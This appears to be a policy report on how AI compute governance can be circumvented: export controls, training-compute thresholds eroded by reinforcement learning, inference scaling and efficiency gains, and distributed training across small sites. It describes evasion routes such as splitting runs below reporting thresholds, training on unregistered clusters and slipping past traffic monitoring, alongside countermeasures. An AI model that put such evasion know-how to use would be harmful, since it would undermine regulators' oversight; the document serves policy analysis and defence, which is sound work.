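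A House committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures into the annual defence bill, and China protested (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026), but Congress had not yet enacted them. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the government up to a year after enactment to require the mechanisms. It applies to chips as they are exported or transferred, so it would not locate the several hundred thousand that smugglers have probably already delivered.

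## Training-compute thresholds and the shift to inference

Export controls restrict who can get AI chips. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have also written rules that apply when the compute used to train a single model passes a set threshold. The developer must then test the model, report on it or publish safety plans, but the rules don't limit how much compute it can use. Developers have since found ways to get far more capability out of the same amount of training, and some highly capable models now fall below the thresholds. Very little of this seems to be a response to the thresholds.

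### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A regulator cannot measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, but a developer can work out the training compute in advance. The standard formula, C = 6ND, estimates the compute C, in FLOP, from the number of parameters N (the numbers that training sets) and the number of tokens D (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Before training its largest Llama 3.1 model, Meta chose the number of parameters, 405 billion, and the number of tokens. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the model's training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

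An inspector can check a training run's total compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. At 40% of their maximum speed, about 32,000 H100s would take three months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP.

Training compute was also a good guide to capability for several years. Ord (2025) explains in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that performance rose fairly predictably with training compute, so a threshold let regulators concentrate on a handful of models and leave the rest of the industry alone. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments writing rules for frontier AI largely assumed that more capable models would come from larger pretraining runs.

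Outsiders without a developer's records have to estimate a model's training compute. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but marks the estimate as low-precision because it comes from the model's benchmark scores. Such an estimate assumes the usual relationship between compute and capability, so it can't reveal a model that is unusually capable for its compute.

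### What the rules require

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report the run to the government and disclose security and risk management | In effect from October 2023 to January 2025, then rescinded |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate the model's safety and attack it to find weaknesses | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
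| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a transparency report and report serious safety incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |

The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. California caps its fines at $1 million, and most of its requirements apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). These developers must publish a safety framework and, according to the National Law Review, send the state a risk assessment every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

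Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's compute total includes pretraining and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law applies from the start of training, since Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes it as covering anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. Ord writes that the European threshold requires oversight only when the developer puts the model on the EU market. That leaves out models that a company uses only internally.

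Both laws add up the compute behind one model, so they miss most of the work that leads to it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs or inference.

### Better models without larger pretraining runs

Reinforcement learning has probably done the most to weaken the link between pretraining and capability. After pretraining, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. Yet Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds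 that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to this kind of training.

California and the EU both count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but a model can still fall below a threshold if its developer cuts pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that methods introduced around September 2024 let developers cut pretraining about tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same result for $20 million and $2 million, a reduction of about 90% in the total. A model that once needed 10^26 FLOP would then need about 1.1 × 10^25, well below California's threshold even though the state counts every operation.

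This was partly a one-off gain. While reinforcement learning made up only 1% of training compute, a developer could multiply it by ten and raise the total by only about 9%. Ord reports that xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for Grok 4 in 2025. From that point, further increases in reinforcement learning compute push a model towards the threshold much as larger pretraining runs do.

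A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. Ord says the EU total includes compute spent running a model to produce training data, while California's definition does not mention it. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should also include the compute used to train its larger teacher. Neither law clearly requires this, and it could be hard to enforce because a developer may not know how much compute another company used to train the teacher.

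| Source of extra capability | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning after pretraining | Counted | Counted |
| Outputs of a stronger model | Producing the outputs counts; training the stronger model apparently does not | Not mentioned |
| Longer computation on each task after release | Not counted, but developers of covered models must consider it when assessing risk | Not counted |
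| Better algorithms | Not counted, because they reduce the compute used | Not counted, for the same reason |

### What inference can buy

Inference-time scaling avoids training-compute thresholds most completely because it happens after training ends. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, cites work suggesting that using ten times as much compute for inference on a task improves performance about as much as using three to ten times as much for pretraining. The gains often level off after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

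In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. By the exchange rate Ord cites, that much extra inference is worth between an 81-fold and a 10,000-fold increase in pretraining. At the low end, the model would perform like one trained with about 8 × 10^25 FLOP and would still not match a model at California's threshold. At the high end, it would match one trained with 10^28. The example uses a value in the middle of this very wide range and assumes that the gains do not level off first. Scaling inference this much is technically possible, since OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

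Capability gained from extra inference is expensive to use because developers must pay for that inference on every task, whereas a larger pretraining run makes a model better at everything it does afterwards. Ord calculates that if a model needs 100 times more inference per task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. A model that depends on heavy inference would therefore spread through the economy more slowly than an equally capable one that does not, giving governments more time to react.

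Moving from training to inference probably reduces the danger from mass deployment but may increase the danger from targeted misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs good answers to a few questions, not millions of copies of the model. Ord thinks inference scaling could increase this risk, because more models would become capable enough if their users were willing to pay for more inference.

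Ord has become more cautious about what the growth of inference means for regulation. In February, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) said that fast growth in inference could "derail" governance through training thresholds. By October, Ord wrote that it could "potentially undermine" them. The later position is easier to defend because models above the threshold can use extra inference too, so the most capable systems are still likely to be heavily trained. The threshold is now a worse guide to which models are dangerous, but it still identifies most frontier models.

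Developers can also train a model on the results of its own inference, as DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. Before each move, the program searched through thousands of possible continuations to choose a better move than its neural network would have chosen alone. It then trained the network to choose those moves without searching. After 40 days its rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol. Even without searching, the final network played at a professional level.

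It is uncertain how much the method would improve language models. Ord noted in October 2025 that no developer had yet used it successfully on them. If it worked, the compute would count towards the EU threshold, but a developer could go through many rounds of improvement before releasing anything in Europe.

### How a fixed threshold erodes

Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start would take about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years, which is a twenty-seventh as much. The European threshold would then be 27 times too high to cover the capability it originally covered.

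The estimates Barnett quotes range from threefold to 60-fold a year, and the threshold erodes far faster at the high end. In the last column below, H100s are again assumed to run at 40% of their maximum speed.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After three years | Hardware needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 H100s for three months |
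| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 120 H100s for three months |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 10^22 | 3 H100s for three months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 1 H100 for about a day and a half |

The range is so wide largely because researchers hold different things constant. Some measure how much compute it takes to predict text equally well, which captures only improvements in pretraining. Others measure how much it takes to reach the same test score, which also captures reinforcement learning, better data and learning from stronger models' outputs. Epoch AI warns that its tenfold figure for the new training methods rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks. Many developers also don't disclose their training compute, so researchers are often comparing estimates.

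A rough check supports at least the bottom of the range. Rahman gives training compute of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 3.3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. V3 used about a sixth of the compute, which works out to a roughly threefold gain in efficiency per year. The true gain was larger, because V3 was generally the better model. A 60-fold gain could be right for one year and one set of tests, but it is hard to believe that rate could last three years.

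For a legal threshold, the relevant rate is how quickly a developer can match a capability that someone else has already reached. Catching up is probably faster than advancing the frontier, since a follower can copy published methods and train on a leader's outputs. According to Barnett, a regulator that wants to stop a given capability therefore has to keep lowering the threshold for monitored data centres, but this eventually stops working because training needs so little compute that developers can do it on clusters nobody monitors.

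As training budgets grow, more models cross a fixed compute threshold each year, even if they are unremarkable by current standards. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would burden fairly harmless models and too narrow a definition would miss dangerous ones. A threshold that isn't updated can eventually cause both problems.

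### Did a threshold shrink any training run?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third below California's threshold. That is probably also less than OpenAI used for its previous model, GPT-4.5. One would expect this if OpenAI had wanted to avoid regulation.

The dates do not fit this explanation, however. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after the federal order ended and almost two months before California's governor signed SB 53. No American rule with a threshold of 10^26 was in force. OpenAI may have expected one, since the California bill was already before the legislature, but a pending bill would have given it little reason to shrink its flagship model. The training run also used more than six times the compute of the EU threshold, so the model was still within European regulators' reach.

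OpenAI had strong commercial reasons for a smaller run. Epoch AI argues that spending on reinforcement learning brought better returns than spending on pretraining, but the new methods needed a lot of experimenting, which is slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI saw it as "a big disaster" that GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for customers. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make little sense if OpenAI were trying to stay below the threshold.

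Newer evidence comes from a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a December 2026 statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used "considerably less". The post adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply points out that the statement covers only most of the Claude models released this year, so the largest ones may well have used more.

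If the statement is right, several of the year's leading models are not "frontier models" under Californian law. Anthropic's upper figure is exactly the legal threshold, which looks a little suspicious, but 10^26 is also a common reference point in the field. A developer deliberately avoiding the threshold would probably train many models with just under 10^26 FLOP and few with far less. Nvidia similarly designed the H20 chip for China to fall just below the export limit.

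Nvidia had much more to gain from staying under its limit than AI developers do, because it could not sell a chip above the limit without a licence. A developer above California's threshold has to publish documents and report incidents, but a company that has trained one frontier model already has many of these duties whatever the size of its next one. No developer is known to have sized a training run to stay under a compute threshold. A developer that had done so would be unlikely to announce it, but the incentive is so weak that there is little reason to suspect it. The displacement rate for the present laws is probably close to zero.

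In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a real cap on training, with developers adopting common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives Anthropic's own figures and sets out the drawbacks. As Lorica summarises the concern, such a limit would give developers an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Anthropic would be one of the companies bound by the limit, so its forecast deserves attention, though it also has an interest in how regulators write any limit.

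### Whether heavy inference can stay hidden

Supporters of compute limits have a reasonable reply to the problem of inference. As Barnett points out, if dangerous capabilities require very large amounts of inference, perhaps only large clusters can supply it, and a government that monitored training would already be watching those clusters.

This depends on how many tasks the user has. Suppose an ordinary answer takes one chip ten seconds. With 10,000 times as much inference, it would take about 28 chip-hours, which a cluster of 100 chips could finish in 17 minutes. Someone with a few dangerous questions would not need a large data centre, but running thousands of AI researchers continuously with that much inference would require an enormous one. The reply is therefore much stronger for large projects, such as automating AI research, than for individual misuse.

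Even large-scale inference may be harder to find than a large training run. Ord notes that inference can be split across many sites more easily than training, which reduces the need for a single giant data centre with a huge power supply. Monitors would have more sites to watch and more companies to deal with. They would also have to distinguish forbidden inference from ordinary commercial inference, which is harder than checking that a data centre is not training at all.

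### Moving thresholds, capability tests and rules for companies

The simplest fix is to revise the threshold. Goodwin explains that California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the law's definitions. Revision can keep up with a slow decline in the compute needed if legislators act on the advice. But if efficiency improves tenfold a year, a threshold two years out of date is a hundred times too high. Frequent cuts would also bring universities and small companies under the law, and some would object.

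Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models trained to make good use of extra inference. For example, a rule could cover every model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, plus those above 10^24 that have had this additional training. Such a rule would cover the right models, but regulators would have to decide which kinds of training qualify, and the rule would lose much of the simplicity that made a threshold attractive.

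Regulators could instead set rules based on what a model can do. EU regulators can already designate a model because of its capabilities, whereas Ord says that California could not adopt such a test under SB 53. The tests would have to give the model a lot of inference compute, or they would miss capabilities that a determined user could draw out. Nobody can run them until there is something to test, which is a major disadvantage because a count of chips and running time gives earlier warning. Pretraining loss is available earlier than test results and helps to forecast how strong a model will be, but two models with the same loss can have very different capabilities, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows.

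The most thorough fix is to attach duties to companies rather than models. A company that spends enough on AI development could then have safety duties covering its experiments, reinforcement learning and unreleased models, however it divides its compute among them. California's revenue test partly does this, but the law still applies only if a company trains a model above 10^26 FLOP. A November 2026 state report went further with proposals, not yet law, for baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and use, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

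A rule for whole companies would have to account for everything their chips do. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing by type of work and publish the totals. In the paper's example, a company slows down by cutting capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%. It could not get around this limit by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because both would count as capabilities research. But someone would have to decide which experiments belong in that category and check that the company had labelled them honestly. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of their method would not withstand companies determined to cheat, though they think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

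Rules for large companies also don't cover capable small ones. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* reproduces the bill's finding that further legislation may be needed for smaller developers or for models behind the frontier. Falling training costs make that need more likely each year, since a company with modest revenue can eventually train models that only the largest companies could train before.

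## Training spread across many small sites

Regulators can enforce a compute threshold only if they can find the training runs that cross it. They have relied on the size of these runs to find them, since a frontier run has needed many thousands of chips in one place. Developers can now train a single model on chips at several sites, over connections far slower than those inside a data centre. No developer is known to have done this to avoid a rule, and the largest public run over the internet used about a twentieth as much compute as the EU threshold. But a stricter limit would give developers a reason to train this way.

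### Why monitors look for large clusters

Ansari argues that governing AI through compute is appealing because outsiders can detect compute, governments can deny access to it, and regulators can count it. Detection depends on the chips being concentrated. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs at well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households. A site that draws that much power is easy to detect. Barnett adds that relatively few large data centres still hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power.

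The American executive order that ended in January 2025 relied on this assumption in its definition of a large cluster. According to Ansari, cloud companies had to report a cluster if it could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s, and the links between its chips were faster than 100 gigabits per second. Several data centres with slower links between them would not have counted as one cluster. That was reasonable as long as slow links prevented data centres from training a large model together.

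In ordinary pretraining, each chip processes a batch of data, works out a small improvement to the model and shares it with all the others before continuing. This happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that each exchange would take eight days over a home internet connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, for a model like DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Training such a model needs about 235,000 exchanges, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

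### Training apart and averaging the results

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication" training. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data. It trains its copy alone for many steps and then sends the others only the change in its parameters. The sites average these changes, update the shared model and start another round from there. If the shared parameters are θ at the start of a round, and site m has reached θ_m by the end of it, then with M sites

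average change = (1/M) × [(θ_1 − θ) + (θ_2 − θ) + … + (θ_M − θ)]

The new shared model is θ moved in the direction of this average, with some weight given to the direction of earlier rounds. In the original experiments, sites could exchange updates once every 500 steps, instead of after every step, with only a small loss of quality.

The loss arises because each copy learns from different data, so the copies drift apart. The average of two good models can be worse than either. Rahman compares this to going down two parallel valleys with a hill between them, where the point halfway between the paths may be on the hill. Training across more sites means averaging more copies.

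Epoch AI estimates from the published experiments that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, 64 sites would need 2.25 times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model, and 10,000 sites would need about six times as much. Nobody has tested the method on anything like 10,000 sites. The performance loss also seems to shrink as models get larger, so six times may be too high for a very large model.

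Google's latest version no longer makes every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a central program that combines updates from whichever groups of chips are ready. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, eight independent groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional system designed to cope with failures. In real training runs of up to 9 billion parameters, eight groups matched ordinary training on standard tests. This doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's estimate, because a model trained with a third less compute might score only slightly lower, and random variation in test scores could easily hide the difference.

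### The public runs so far

Large companies use these methods to link their own data centres. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, and Google trained Gemini 1.5, at more than one site. Smaller open projects use them to pool chips from many contributors over the internet. The table lists the main internet runs and Google's test of its new method. The compute figure for Consilience is an estimate based on its parameters and training tokens.

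| Run | Date | Parameters | Training compute | Distance below the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 167 times |
| Consilience, first run | 2025 | 40 billion | About 2.9 × 10^23 | 35 times |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 21 times |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo test | April 2026 | 12 billion | Not published | Unknown |

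Covenant-72B is also about 208 times below California's threshold. Import AI (2025) describes an earlier experiment that used DiLoCoX, a variant of DiLoCo, on a larger model with 107 billion parameters. But Rahman still counts Covenant-72B as the largest published run based on DiLoCo, so the DiLoCoX experiment presumably used much less data. Google trained its 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have been over the same links.

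*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. At least 70 contributors took part, with about 17 supplying updates to the model at any one time. An automatic check scored each contribution, because strangers might send faulty or copied work. Communication now caused little delay. The chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, up from 82% for INTELLECT-1, even though the new model was seven times larger.

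The finished model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text. Covenant's developers also had better training data to choose from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The result was good for distributed training, but Llama 2, released in 2023, was an old standard for AI.

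Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining because sites can generate attempts at a task separately and exchange much less data. In 2025 Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 machines to train a 32-billion-parameter model called INTELLECT-2 this way. If more of a model's capability comes from reinforcement learning, more of its development can happen outside large clusters. But the early evidence is mixed. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than the model it started from, possibly for reasons unrelated to the distributed set-up. Prime Intellect then trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

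### How fast the gap is closing

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in training runs distributed over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If that growth continued from Covenant-72B, distributed runs would cross the EU threshold around spring 2027 and California's around the end of that year. They would take about five and a half years from late 2025 to catch up with frontier runs, which are also growing.

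Growth has been slower recently. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which came out about 15 months earlier, so compute grew only about fivefold a year. At that rate, an internet run would reach the EU threshold in early 2028 and California's in mid-2029, and internet runs would hardly gain on the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but the 20-fold estimate includes years when the projects were tiny and easy to scale up.

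A shortage of chips is likely to limit this kind of training before a lack of technique does. In late 2025 the largest active network had about a 300th of the training capacity of a frontier data centre. Epoch AI compares it with Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, Folding@home had enough raw computing power for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is twice the EU threshold but a fifth of California's. Kryś and colleagues warn against converting the figure directly, because training a model is a very different kind of work. Bitcoin's network suggests that larger networks are possible, since its equipment cost about $30 billion, enough to pay for a frontier-scale AI data centre. But its owners earn money from it, and an open AI project would have to offer contributors something comparable. Epoch AI thinks such projects are unlikely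 to gather a frontier amount of compute this decade.

### Power, spare chips and open projects

The large companies spread training out mainly to get enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest runs will need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which few places can supply. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt single sites first. Shilov (2026) reported in November, in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, that clusters of 100,000 or more accelerators were already outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to link them across regions.

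Google has other reasons for spreading training across sites. Douillard writes that the company can use idle chips wherever they are and combine old and new generations in the same run. A breakdown at one site no longer stops the rest.

Open distributed-training projects aim to build models that no large company controls, using hardware the projects could not afford to buy. According to Kryś and colleagues, the leading start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. Prime Intellect hoped to match OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year, but training runs over the public internet fell far short of that goal.

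None of these developers was trying to escape regulation, so the displacement rate here is zero as far as anyone knows. Their runs are not especially hidden either. A company's gigawatt sites are visible from the air, even if outsiders don't know which ones are working together. Covenant's contributors coordinated through a public blockchain, and its developers published the model and intermediate versions of it, which is much more than OpenAI or Anthropic disclose. But all these developers' work makes displacement easier for anyone who later has a reason to attempt it.

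### Splitting, spreading and shutting down

Kryś and colleagues name three risks for governance. The most direct is "compute structuring", in which a developer divides one large run into pieces that each fall below a reporting threshold. The term comes from banking, where customers sometimes split a large deposit into small ones to avoid a report. The EU and Californian rules would still count the pieces as one run, so a developer that didn't report it would be secretly violating them. But, as with rented chips, no single cloud company would see the whole project. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try this.

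They also expect powerful models to spread to more people, because groups without a large data centre could train their own. A weaker model from an open network makes little difference as long as companies publish strong models for anyone to download, but it would matter more if they stopped.

The remaining risk is that nobody could switch a model off. A government can order a data centre to stop, but a network with no central operator has nobody to take the order, and it can replace contributors who leave. No training network is fully decentralised yet, though some developers are aiming for it. Publishing a finished model's weights already causes most of this problem, since anyone can copy them. But running many copies of a large model still takes specialised hardware, mostly in data centres that a government can reach. Kryś and colleagues worry that decentralised training networks could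 eventually run models too.

They also see benefits. Hospitals and other owners of private data could help train a model without handing the data over, and collectively owned models could limit the power of a few companies. A ban on the technique would give up these benefits and would also stop Google, which uses it for ordinary reasons.

Open networks can use only as many chips as people will lend them, but a rich company or a state could buy its own. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes from a simulation that a determined, well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold using only sites too small to require registration, though at a much higher cost than in one data centre. The main uncertainty is scale, because the simulation extrapolates far beyond experiments with at most 16 copies of fairly small models. Rahman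 considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

### Countermeasures

Rahman also rates the possible countermeasures. The ratings are one researcher's judgement rather than the results of tests.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
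| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Watching internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

A chip registry is useful even when there is no large building to find. Spreading a training run across sites wastes compute, so the developer needs more chips than it would at one site. A registry that covered most of the world's chips would make it hard to collect them unnoticed. If the chips also reported their locations, it would be a warning if a large number of them stopped reporting. But most chips already in use cannot report their locations, and the registry would initially be missing chips that had been smuggled.

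Regulators have so far measured clusters by speed alone, but the memory at each site also matters because it limits the size of the model the site can train. Rahman suggests that owners register any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, even if it is slower. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of a secret run of 10^25 FLOP by about half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Ordinary research workstations would stay below the limit. But a fixed memory limit, like a compute threshold, will become less effective as developers learn to make smaller models more capable.

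More sites also mean more people who know about the project, because someone has to buy, install and repair the equipment at each one. Any of them could report it. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and the US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reporting export violations. Rahman would extend such rewards to reports of unauthorised training. They would work less well against a foreign government, whose employees risk far more by talking. Even so, insiders were important in exposing Iraq's enrichment programme and the Soviet biological weapons programme, without any reward scheme.

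Financial investigators could look for large orders of AI chips divided among many small buyers. These might stand out in the same way as the split deposits that banks already watch for. This should work best against private companies in market economies. Iraq's state-backed front companies bought a great deal before anyone stopped them.

Inspectors could then visit a suspected site at short notice, as American and Russian inspectors did at each other's nuclear bases for years. Records and staff at one site could lead them to the rest of the network. But with newer methods, training can carry on after a site is lost, so Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites simultaneously. Inspectors also need a reason to visit a particular site, and with hundreds of small sites they would depend heavily on the registry, the whistleblowers and the financial records to provide that reason.

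The sites have to communicate, so a monitor could watch their internet traffic, but Rahman gives this method the lowest rating. Most traffic is encrypted, so a monitor can see how much data is moving and where it is going but not what it contains. DiLoCo is designed to reduce the amount, which can fall below what an ordinary household connection carries. Kryś and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They think cloud companies might detect a divided run from the volume and destinations of their traffic if they shared information with each other, which they currently don't do. That might catch a careless customer, but Kryś and colleagues, like Barnett, accept that a skilled one could probably evade detection.

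Training methods that need little communication also weaken Scher and Thiergart's idea of throttling the links between groups of chips. In Google's simulation, such a method cut the bandwidth needed to train across eight data centres from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. A throttle would have to be more than 200 times tighter to hinder training as much as before.

### Whether any of this is realistic

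Governments failed to stop file sharing, so it is reasonable to doubt that they could police distributed computing. Anyone can download the methods, and the equipment at each site may be no larger than a university laboratory's. Kryś and colleagues themselves see "no clear way of overseeing or regulating" open networks if these grow quickly. Epoch AI concludes more narrowly that if regulators can enforce rules only in large data centres, distributed projects limit which models the rules can affect.

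The comparison with file sharing leaves out the hardware. Copying a film needs no special hardware, but a training run needs thousands of specialised chips that come from a handful of factories, and spreading the run across many sites increases the number needed. Governments could miss some chips and still prevent a dangerous run, as long as the untracked ones were too few or too hard to bring together. That is still demanding, but much easier than policing everyone with an internet connection.

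This reply works for the frontier but less well for capabilities that are a few years old. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, then in under three years a run the size of Covenant-72B could match a model trained today with 10^25 FLOP, even if the network didn't grow. Regulators could require registration of ever smaller clusters, but before long the rule would cover the workstations that Rahman's memory limit was meant to exempt.

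## Anthropic's 2026 training delay and the research that went on

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay held back the largest and most visible stage of development, but most of the rest continued, including smaller-scale research. Under one forecasting model, the six weeks would postpone dangerous AI by only two or three days. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its research, which could have a larger effect despite being shorter.

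### Three voluntary steps

Amodei wrote that Anthropic needed the time mainly to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No safety incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and other projects, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

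Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for capabilities research.

No law required any of this, and Anthropic can change or drop any step at any time. It also decides which models count as advancing the frontier. A model only slightly better than the last might not trigger the wait, and several such models could add up to a large advance.

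### What outsiders can check

Nobody can confirm the delay by looking at Anthropic's data centres, because chips running experiments look much like chips pretraining a model. On LessWrong, a reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent these weeks on later training anyway. Another reader replied that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause. That might deter a lie, but an employee would have little to expose if Anthropic had paused pretraining as it said, in weeks when it had planned none.

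Outside evaluators working inside the company could check more. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called this access the key step for verifying any promise about pace. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. They could confirm when pretraining starts and which model the researchers are using, though the public would still depend on what the evaluators are free to publish.

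Evaluators may not be free to publish much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing information that could speed up other developers. Coe and Vaynman describe how states face the same conflict between disclosing evidence and protecting sensitive information.

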